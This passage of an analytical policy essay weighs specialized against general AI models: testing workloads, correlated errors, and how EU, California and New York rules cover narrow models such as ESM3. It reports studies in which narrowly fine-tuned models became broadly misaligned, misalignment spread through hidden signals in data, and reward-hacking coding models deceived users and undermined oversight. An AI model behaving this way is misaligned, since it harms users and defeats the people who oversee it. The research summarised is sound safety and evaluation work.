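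By November, OpenAI also had a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, that it said beat the general GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of them were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many working attacks as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because GPT-6 Cyber also has a newer base model. At first, only selected customers could use GPT-6 Cyber.

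Other labs restrict access without building a separate model. Google gives vetted defenders its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic gives vetted users in its Glasswing program abilities that its public models might block. iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic now has several levels of access.

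These products show that a specialized model can also be tightly controlled. GPT-6 Cyber has a narrower purpose than GPT-6 Astra, and far fewer people can use it. But the products are not good evidence that data scarcity leads to specialization, because a lab has reason to offer them even when training text is plentiful.

General models may also take over some work from narrow models that universities and research institutes build. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that the company's general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for some of the designs across five targets. These results don't establish that GPT-6 is better than the best narrow protein models. If general models become better, protein design will depend more on a few large companies.

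### Shared bases and shared errors

Models with the same base can fail in the same way at the same time. In the example of forty firms, suppose each base model has a 3 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw that every derivative inherits. The chance that at least one base is flawed is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 percent, and a flaw would affect at least eight firms at once. If all forty firms had independent bases with the same 3 percent risk, the average number of firms with a flawed model would still be 1.2, but the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 50,000.

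Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong, so that two models wouldn't count as similar just because both are usually right.

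On the smaller leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. The random baseline is probably too low, so the comparison makes the models' errors look somewhat more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even unrelated people would often choose the same one.

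Sharing a base architecture raised the match rate on the larger leaderboard by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using several bases therefore helps but leaves much of the correlation in place, so the calculation for forty independent bases is too optimistic.

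A buyer may not know which models are related. On the smaller leaderboard, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Language models ranked 60 résumés for each job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75 percent would have got none. Some of the 20 percent may have been poor candidates, so rejecting them may not have been an error.

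*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) looks at derivatives more directly, describing text classifiers that researchers fine-tuned from different foundation models. A foundation model that gave relatively good or bad results on one dataset tended to do the same on the others, which included financial news and messages labelled by emotion. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't erase the base model's influence, though these were simple classifiers, and extensive medical or legal training might change a model's errors more.

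*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of shared flaws.

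### The political argument

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known political case that AI capability was spreading across many companies in August 2025. In a post reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that predictions of one company racing ahead had been wrong. He said that five American companies had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another, and that the models were "becoming increasingly specialized in personality, modes, coding and math". He also expected open-source models to offer most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and many companies to build applications for particular industries. He concluded that capabilities were more decentralized than many people had predicted, and he welcomed this because he feared a combination of corporate and state power.

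Sacks was mostly describing general models with different strengths, not domain models. Five companies are much better than one for anyone worried about monopoly, but five is still few, and firms that build applications on their models still depend on them. Sacks acknowledged that the market might consolidate once the investment boom ended.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who reposted the argument, agreed with Sacks and found the critical replies unconvincing. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) added that a company that doesn't exist yet could displace today's leaders, as Google did in internet search. That example supports Sacks's point about competition, but not the idea that capability would stay dispersed, because Google went on to dominate search.

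The events of 2026 fit his account less well. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models offline in June to comply with a government order barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use one of them, Mythos 5. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. Sacks, by then co-leading the president's technology council, said Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington that he had created a cyber weapon.

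The restrictions suggest that officials thought a few companies were well ahead, at least in cybersecurity, because there would have been little reason to restrict individual models if similar abilities were already widely available. The restrictions also gave the government a say in which customers those companies could serve, which is close to the combination of corporate and state power that Sacks had warned about. OpenAI objected to making such government approval the long-term default and released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

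## The work of testing many narrow models

A government can closely examine each of a handful of powerful general models. If developers offered fifty domain models instead, testers would have fifty smaller jobs, plus the job of checking what people could do by connecting the models. The total work would probably be greater. How much greater depends mostly on whether testing a base model can replace testing all its derivatives, and experiments with fine-tuning suggest that it usually can't.

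### Why one narrow model is easier to test

Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a task-specific system can have a clear target, a limited scope and repeatable results. Its developers trained it to predict one kind of outcome, so testers know what to measure. They also know what kind of input it will receive and can cover most of it. Two teams using the same data and measure should get the same result. For a weather model such as GraphCast, testers can compare its forecasts for past dates with the recorded weather.

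A general model has no single task to test. Testers give it questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but those questions often have little in common with the work people use it for. Its performance also depends on the prompt, any fine-tuning and the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that testing a general model on its own can reveal much about the harm it might do in a particular product.

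Fine-tuned general models may not be as easy to test, because they still count as general-purpose in this scheme. A tax model built this way might be able to answer a question about poisons, and testers who asked only about tax would not find out. The easy tests suit GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 better than fine-tuned models, which would probably make up most of the market for domain models.

Accuracy tests also don't measure the risk of misuse. As a model gets better at predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity, it becomes more useful to vaccine designers and to anyone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Someone who understands both biology and security has to judge that risk. A narrow scope still saves evaluators a lot of work, since they don't need to test a weather model like GraphCast for knowledge of poisons.

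### Adding up the work

A rough formula for the evaluation burden of n models is:

B = Σ (F + c × hᵢ) + p × n(n − 1)/2 + t × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

F is the fixed work of testing any model, such as getting access, learning how it works and writing up the results. Model i has hᵢ relevant hazards, and c is the work of testing for one of them. The last two terms cover combinations of models, where p is the work of testing a pair and t is the work of testing a group of three.

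Suppose the fixed work for each model takes ten days of expert time, and testing each hazard, pair or triple takes five days. The general model has 20 relevant hazards, and each of the 50 narrow models has two. An expert works 220 days a year.

| What to test | Number | Expert days | Years of one expert's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | 1 | 110 | 0.5 |
| Narrow models, one at a time | 50 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
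| All pairs of narrow models | 1,225 | 6,125 | 28 |
| All triples of narrow models | 19,600 | 98,000 | 445 |

The testing times are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A narrow model takes less than a fifth as long to test as the general one, yet the fifty together take nine times as long. Part of the reason is that each of the 20 hazards comes up in five models on average, which makes 100 hazard tests in total. If each hazard came up in only one model, testing all fifty would take 600 days.

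This comparison is somewhat unfair to narrow models, because several companies sell general models and people connect those to other tools too. But a general model already combines many abilities, so a tester who gives it a realistic task checks some of the combinations at once. With separate models, the tester has to connect them first.

Updates add to the work. If every developer released two versions a year, the work in the table would double. A new version of just one narrow model would raise new questions about the 49 pairs that include it.

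### Where testers can save work

Reusing tests is the easiest way to save work, because much of the work goes into designing them. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MedHarm, a test of 1,100 risky medical questions on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. People with medical backgrounds reviewed and rewrote the questions over several rounds. An AI model could then grade the answers, and the researchers ran the test on 15 models. If four of the five days per hazard in the example went into design, testers who reused their designs could do all 100 hazard tests in 180 days instead of 500.

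A mistake in a shared test can also affect every result. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The search at first missed phrases typed with a curly apostrophe, which made one model's rate of harmful answers look several times higher than it was, as if fine-tuning had destroyed its safety.

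Sampling can reduce the work of testing combinations but is a poor way to find rare dangers. Testing 61 of the 1,225 pairs, chosen at random, would take 305 days. Testers would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous pair if there were 50, but a 5 percent chance if there were only one.

Choosing pairs by risk works better when testers know where to look. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, concentrates on tools that help with biological design, engineering or planning experiments, especially when an AI agent can run them. It gives little attention to tools for harmless classification or quality control. If three of the fifty models were agents and eight were design tools, testers could start with the 24 pairs that combine an agent with a design tool, but they would miss any danger that nobody had thought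 of.

Testing each shared base once looks like the biggest saving for single models. Suppose the fifty models were built from three bases. Three full tests at 110 days each, plus a two-day check of every derivative, would take 430 days, less than half the original 1,000. But this makes sense only if fine-tuning leaves the base's safety mostly intact.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This result, which they called emergent misalignment, is a strong reason to doubt that training a model on a narrow task affects only its behavior on that task.

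Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

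Training on wrong answers caused misalignment whichever field they came from, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a developer is less likely to notice them in a training set. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate only to between 20 and 25 percent.

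These experiments are a poor guide to how often ordinary domain training goes wrong, because the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The problem was also easy to reverse. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to realign the model trained on insecure code.

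They also found a way to detect the misalignment with little testing. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Measuring such patterns on even a single prompt could separate the misaligned models from the others they studied. A developer could run a check like this on every derivative, but an outside tester would need access to the model's internal activity.

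Testers might still be able to use the original model to decide which questions to ask its fine-tuned derivatives. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment appeared much more on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped to predict its scores on them afterwards.

### Safety after ordinary domain training

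Ordinary domain data can weaken safety too, though usually by less. Researchers often measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models from five families for ordinary tasks raised the average rate from 32.21 to 39.91 percent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics weakened safety the most.

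Paramkusham found a smaller effect in three models with 1 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. The study covered health, law and finance in 216 runs. In the two models that already had safety training, standard fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for one model trained on health data. That model also lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on a test of common falsehoods after training on health or finance, while another gained about 2 points after training on law or finance.

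When the training was repeated with different random choices, the resulting models performed nearly the same in the domain but gave harmful answers at noticeably different rates. Two derivatives that look the same to a customer may therefore differ in safety.

Medical models differ even more. Li and colleagues tested several from the Llama 3.1 family, all with 8 billion parameters, on the MedHarm questions:

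| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| General model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Aloe Beta | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

A tester who relied on the general model's result would be nearly right about one medical model and badly wrong about another. How a developer fine-tunes a model evidently matters as much as the model's subject.

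Nakao and Takemoto (2026) got a different result in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They found no significant overall difference in safety between 14 medical models and their general counterparts. Seven of the 14 were safer, including the UltraMedical models, which violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts.

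The two studies probably disagree because the general models were not equally safe on their tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely gave unsafe answers to the MedHarm questions, so fine-tuning could easily make it worse. In the robot study, all 17 Llama models violated medical ethics in more than 60 percent of their responses, which left much less room for fine-tuning to reduce safety. Neither study supports testing the base model once and assuming the result applies to its fine-tuned versions.

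Testers could instead run the reusable tests on every derivative and save expert time for those whose results had changed. The example's two-day check would then have to include real hazard tests, and models with large changes would need much longer. The total would probably still be below 1,000 days, but the saving would be smaller than it first appeared.

Developers could also share a safety filter, a separate model that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the derivative. Testers would have to examine the filter only once per field. In Li and colleagues' tests, a filter called Llama Guard blocked 98.6 percent of the dangerous medical questions, but also 7.4 percent of ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2 percent of the ordinary questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones. A filter also can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight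 derivative and running it without one.

Repairs to a model need their own tests. *SafeGene* describes a reusable add-on that reduced the attack success rate in every family with almost no loss of accuracy. But when Paramkusham tried a common remedy, mixing safety examples into domain training, the two safety-trained models complied with harmful requests more often, by an average of 9.6 points.

### How many models there are to test

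Forecasts of model numbers mostly cover large general models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a threshold in European law. It projects the total computing power available for AI, assumes a share for training, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The median estimates are 45 models by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval: 103 to 306).

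The early evidence fits the forecast fairly well. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and another 22 that might qualify, which was already within the range of 32 to 64 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of the year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

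Testers who care only about the most advanced models face a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much computation as the largest model so far, with little change between 2025 and 2028. By contrast, the total number of models above a fixed computation threshold rises because computation becomes cheaper and older models remain in the count.

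Neither count is a good measure of specialization, because Kumar and Manning left out modified versions of existing models and Epoch AI doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Epoch AI also looked for biology models above the threshold and found none. The formula C = 6ND puts Evo 2's training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Thousands of narrow models could exist without changing the official count.

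Derivatives already far outnumber large general models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a search of a public model library that found about 2,700 models labelled as derivatives of four small bases. The researchers narrowed the list using keywords and an AI model, then read the best-documented entries and typically chose three or four derivatives of each base. This was a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but a developer who had removed a model's safeguards would have little reason to document it well. The 2,700 derivatives make about 3.6 million pairs, too many to test.

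### The survey of biology tools

The best example of testers trying to keep up with narrow models comes from biology. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed AI tools that could help with tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will behave. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of them, about 5 percent (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*).

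RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools from eight categories by the misuse each could assist, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. Thirteen of them, or 23 percent, received a red rating, for high concern, and 15 received an amber one, which calls for a closer look. The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so the share of all 1,131 tools that would get a red rating is probably much lower.

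Even these assessments were meant only to show which tools needed deeper examination. More than 60 percent of the tools in the highest-risk group were open source. Outside experts can test such tools without asking permission, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a survey like this soon goes out of date.

RAND plans to replace the one-off survey with a continuously updated one. Software would search the web for new tools, and a language model would use their technical descriptions to flag which tools experts should review first. This would reduce the fixed work per model, but it would rely on developers describing their tools accurately. Choosing which combinations to test is more manageable here than the pair counts suggest. Five leading general agents and the 13 red-rated tools would make 65 pairs, which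 would take a few hundred days of work to test at the example's rate.

### Who would do the testing

Government testing teams are small for such a task. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 employees in 2026, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Forty people working 220 days a year would supply 8,800 working days. Testing the fifty narrow models in the example, and every pair of them, would take 7,125 of those days, leaving 1,675 for general models and all other work.

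A shortage of experts may limit testing before a shortage of time does. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but the unit needs doctors to judge medical answers and biologists to judge protein designs. Such experts are hard to recruit, and very few of the physicians invited to compare OpenEvidence with general models completed the evaluation. Testing general models also requires these experts, because people use those models in the same fields. But with narrow models, the same small group might have to examine ten medical products from ten developers instead of the medical answers of three general models.

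Specialization could also bring in more testers. A medicines regulator or a bank supervisor already knows its field and could test models made for it, while a central AI office tested the base models they share. This would work best for products with one clear use. No one would clearly be responsible for testing pairs of models from different fields.

### Specialists that never leave the lab

None of these counts includes specialist branches, such as the twelve that Upstage trained for Solar Open 2. Testing all twelve at 20 days each would take 240 days, more than twice as long as testing the released model. The argument for skipping these tests is that customers never use the branches, and a fault in one may disappear when they are merged.

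But a fault can also pass to the merged model in a form very hard to see. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. They then had it write sequences of numbers and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model could still become misaligned by training on the remaining sequences, even though reading them would not have revealed the problem.

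DeepSeek and Upstage use on-policy distillation instead, and the number experiment doesn't prove that misalignment would spread the same way there. But a student that learns from a specialist's full probabilities gets much more information about that specialist than a list of numbers would provide, so the risk seems worth checking for.

Specialized coding models deserve particular attention because developers train many of them with rewards from automatic tests that a model may learn to cheat. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but the models deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

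A developer could screen each branch before merging it, using a few dozen questions and a measurement of its internal activity. This would take far less than 20 days and would help trace the source if the merged model later behaved badly. An outside tester can't do the same without the developer's help. Upstage and DeepSeek have published descriptions of their specialists, but a closed lab can train fifty branches without telling anyone they exist.

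## Which narrow models the law covers

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but outsiders can test a closed one only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to cooperate. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, which they define by how much computation was used in training and how general the model is. A narrow model can fall short of both criteria and still be dangerous. Current rules in all three places exclude ESM3, the protein model.

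### Why lawmakers count operations

Training computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, using little more than the formula C = 6ND. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the reviewers must consider whether developers can apply a definition in advance, how simple it is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computation threshold does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because the leading American labs don't publish the size of their training sets.

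At 20 tokens per parameter, the thresholds in these laws correspond to models of roughly these sizes:

| Operations | Legal effect | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: one sign of a general-purpose model | 29 billion | 580 billion |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: frontier model | 910 billion | 18 trillion |

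A model trained from scratch on scarce data will rarely get near these thresholds. A field with 10 billion tokens of its own supports a model of about 500 million parameters, which takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about 1/3,300 of the lowest threshold. Even the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1, the hospital model, took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, although most of its training text came from the internet. If data scarcity did push developers towards many small models, frontier rules would not cover most of them, even if no one was trying to avoid the rules.

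### The European definition

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that use them. Article 3(63), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and become part of many other systems. A model used only for research or prototyping doesn't count until it goes on the market.

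The Act does not define "significant generality". Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the articles, suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more specific test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²².

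The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10²³ operations as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. By the usual formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, more than 800 times the compute-optimal amount. The guidelines therefore leave out many models that Recital 98 would include.

The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes no other kind of output makes a model capable of as much. The definition excludes models for chess, video games, weather or physical systems. It also excludes models that only transcribe speech or sharpen images, even if they pass the computation test, and models that generate song lyrics but can do little else.

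The test is only indicative, so a model may pass and still be too narrow, or fail and still be general enough. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

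A model can fall very close to this threshold. Pretraining the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, counting the 49 billion parameters used for each token. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used in training, so post-training could easily bring the total above 10²⁵.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10²⁵ presumption (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

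### Applying the definition to ESM3

ESM3 works with a protein's sequence of chemical units, its three-dimensional structure and its biological function. A user supplies what is known, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, made versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download a 1.4-billion-parameter version, but the larger ones are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests for safety.

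*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives ESM3's training computation as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times the guidelines' threshold. But ESM3 produces proteins, not human language, and comes closest to language in the keywords users can enter to describe a protein's function. The model also resembles the models of physical systems that the guidelines exclude. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

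They attribute the 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, which can't be right. Training its 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. The larger figure is almost certainly for the 98-billion-parameter version. The gap in the rules is therefore wider than they suggest, because the smallest version, which anyone can run without a safety filter, falls below the computation threshold as well as failing the language test.

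One can still reasonably argue that ESM3 is general-purpose under the Act itself. All its versions have more than a billion parameters, which Recital 98 suggests is a sign of generality, and other software can use its results. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that would fold into a given shape and label what a protein does, but it is unclear whether these are "distinct tasks" or versions of one task. Recital 99 supports the opposite view, since its examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

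Evo 2, the DNA model that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies as general-purpose, would normally fail the guidelines' test too. Its training compute was about 22 times the 10²³ threshold, but it doesn't generate language either.

### Whether the gap matters

Qureshi and colleagues judged the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They thought a model like ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, based on the model's documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments. They also acknowledged that their framework compresses major practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into a single step.

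Qureshi and colleagues also describe the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much real-world risk, and that there are few good models for assessing that risk. As Qureshi and colleagues present this view, a tool matters only if it can change the outcome by itself. They reply, citing earlier mathematical work, that making several steps somewhat easier can also matter.

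Both sides have a point, as a simple calculation shows. If each of seven steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. A tool that raises four of those chances to 60 percent doubles this to 1.6 percent. But if one of the other three steps has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same tool raises the overall chance from about 1.6 in a million to 3.2 in a million. The risk doubles in both cases, but the increase is thousands of times larger in the first.

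The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the remaining steps are, which an analysis of ESM3 alone can't settle. This uncertainty is a good reason to require a risk assessment, which a developer can do without first proving that its model is dangerous. It is a weaker reason to strictly limit a tool that also helps people design vaccines and medicines.

### How the EU could cover ESM3

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the tasks a model can do without further training and its reach among businesses. The annex, as published by the Future of Life Institute, also mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input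 and output.

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is one, contrary to the most natural reading of its own guidelines. It would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. EvolutionaryScale could contest both decisions. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer that the Commission also revise its guidelines.

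One possible revision, which the Commission could make by itself, is to count a model as general if it can do many distinct tasks within a single field. Because this test would not depend on whether the field is dangerous, it would probably also cover Aurora, Microsoft's adaptable weather model. Microsoft would then have to write documentation and a copyright policy for a model that poses no obvious risk of misuse.

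Amending the Act would be more precise. Legislators could let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would probably be slow, since the EU spent about eight months on its 2026 amendments, which delayed several rules and banned some uses but did not close this gap.

Qureshi and colleagues also suggest using other laws. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology but don't list biological AI models, and adding them would not stop misuse inside the EU. A proposed European Biotech Act could include rules for such models, but it is still at an early stage.

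These remedies would do little about copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, and would mainly affect later versions and other developers' models. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, so it might not cover some biology tools even with a broader definition.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

Derivatives of general-purpose models would probably make up most of the market for domain models, so it matters whether the companies that make them take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, for an ordinary general-purpose model, the company only has to document its changes and the new training data.

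Hardly any domain training reaches this level. A company that fine-tunes all of a model's parameters uses the same amount of computation per token as the original developer, so it would need about a third as many tokens to reach it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that is 1.9 trillion tokens. Training on 300 million tokens of domain text five times uses 1.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that.

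If a company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters and no systemic risk, the limit would be about 800 billion tokens of training data, still far more than most fields have.

The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so a company could make a model unsafe while staying far below the one-third threshold.

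A company can usually avoid a provider's duties under the AI Act by fine-tuning an existing model, which also saves the cost of pretraining. The Act may therefore encourage derivatives, but it gives companies only a weak reason to build narrow foundation models from scratch to escape the definition.

The law treats a lab's own derivatives differently. Freshfields explains that the Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its development and use unless another company significantly modifies it. So if OpenAI fine-tuned a base model into a product like GPT-Rosalind, its existing duties for that model would probably still apply. It is less clear whether the law covers specialist branches, because the definition excludes models still in development. But a provider of a model with systemic risk must manage risks over the model's whole lifecycle, which arguably includes the branches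 the provider merges.

### Rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act also regulates some AI systems according to their use, whether or not the model inside is general-purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields with high-risk uses. A second high-risk group is AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards for data quality, documentation and quality management, among other duties.

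A model that only ranks résumés is too narrow to be general-purpose, but the law treats using it to select job applicants as high-risk. A drug company that designs enzymes with ESM3 isn't working in any of the fields the law lists as high-risk. So the résumé model will face stricter rules than ESM3, even though only ESM3 raises concerns about weapons. This is because the high-risk rules mainly protect people from bad decisions and unsafe products, while the rules on systemic risk were supposed to deal with catastrophes.

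Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the listed fields from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028. A system from the listed fields that is on the market by December 2027 must comply only if its provider substantially modifies it later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they aren't modified.

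The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a role that can make AI in a product high-risk. AI that only improves performance, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. As a result, many narrow industrial models will probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

Someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties for it. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. But it can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms of use can shift much of the burden to its customers.

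Specialization could also divide enforcement among more authorities. The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office would therefore supervise most of the products if one lab sold forty specialized products based on its own model, but authorities in up to 27 countries could be involved if forty other firms sold similar products based on that model. Those authorities may know more about particular fields, but they would find it harder to notice a flaw shared by all forty products.

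### California and New York

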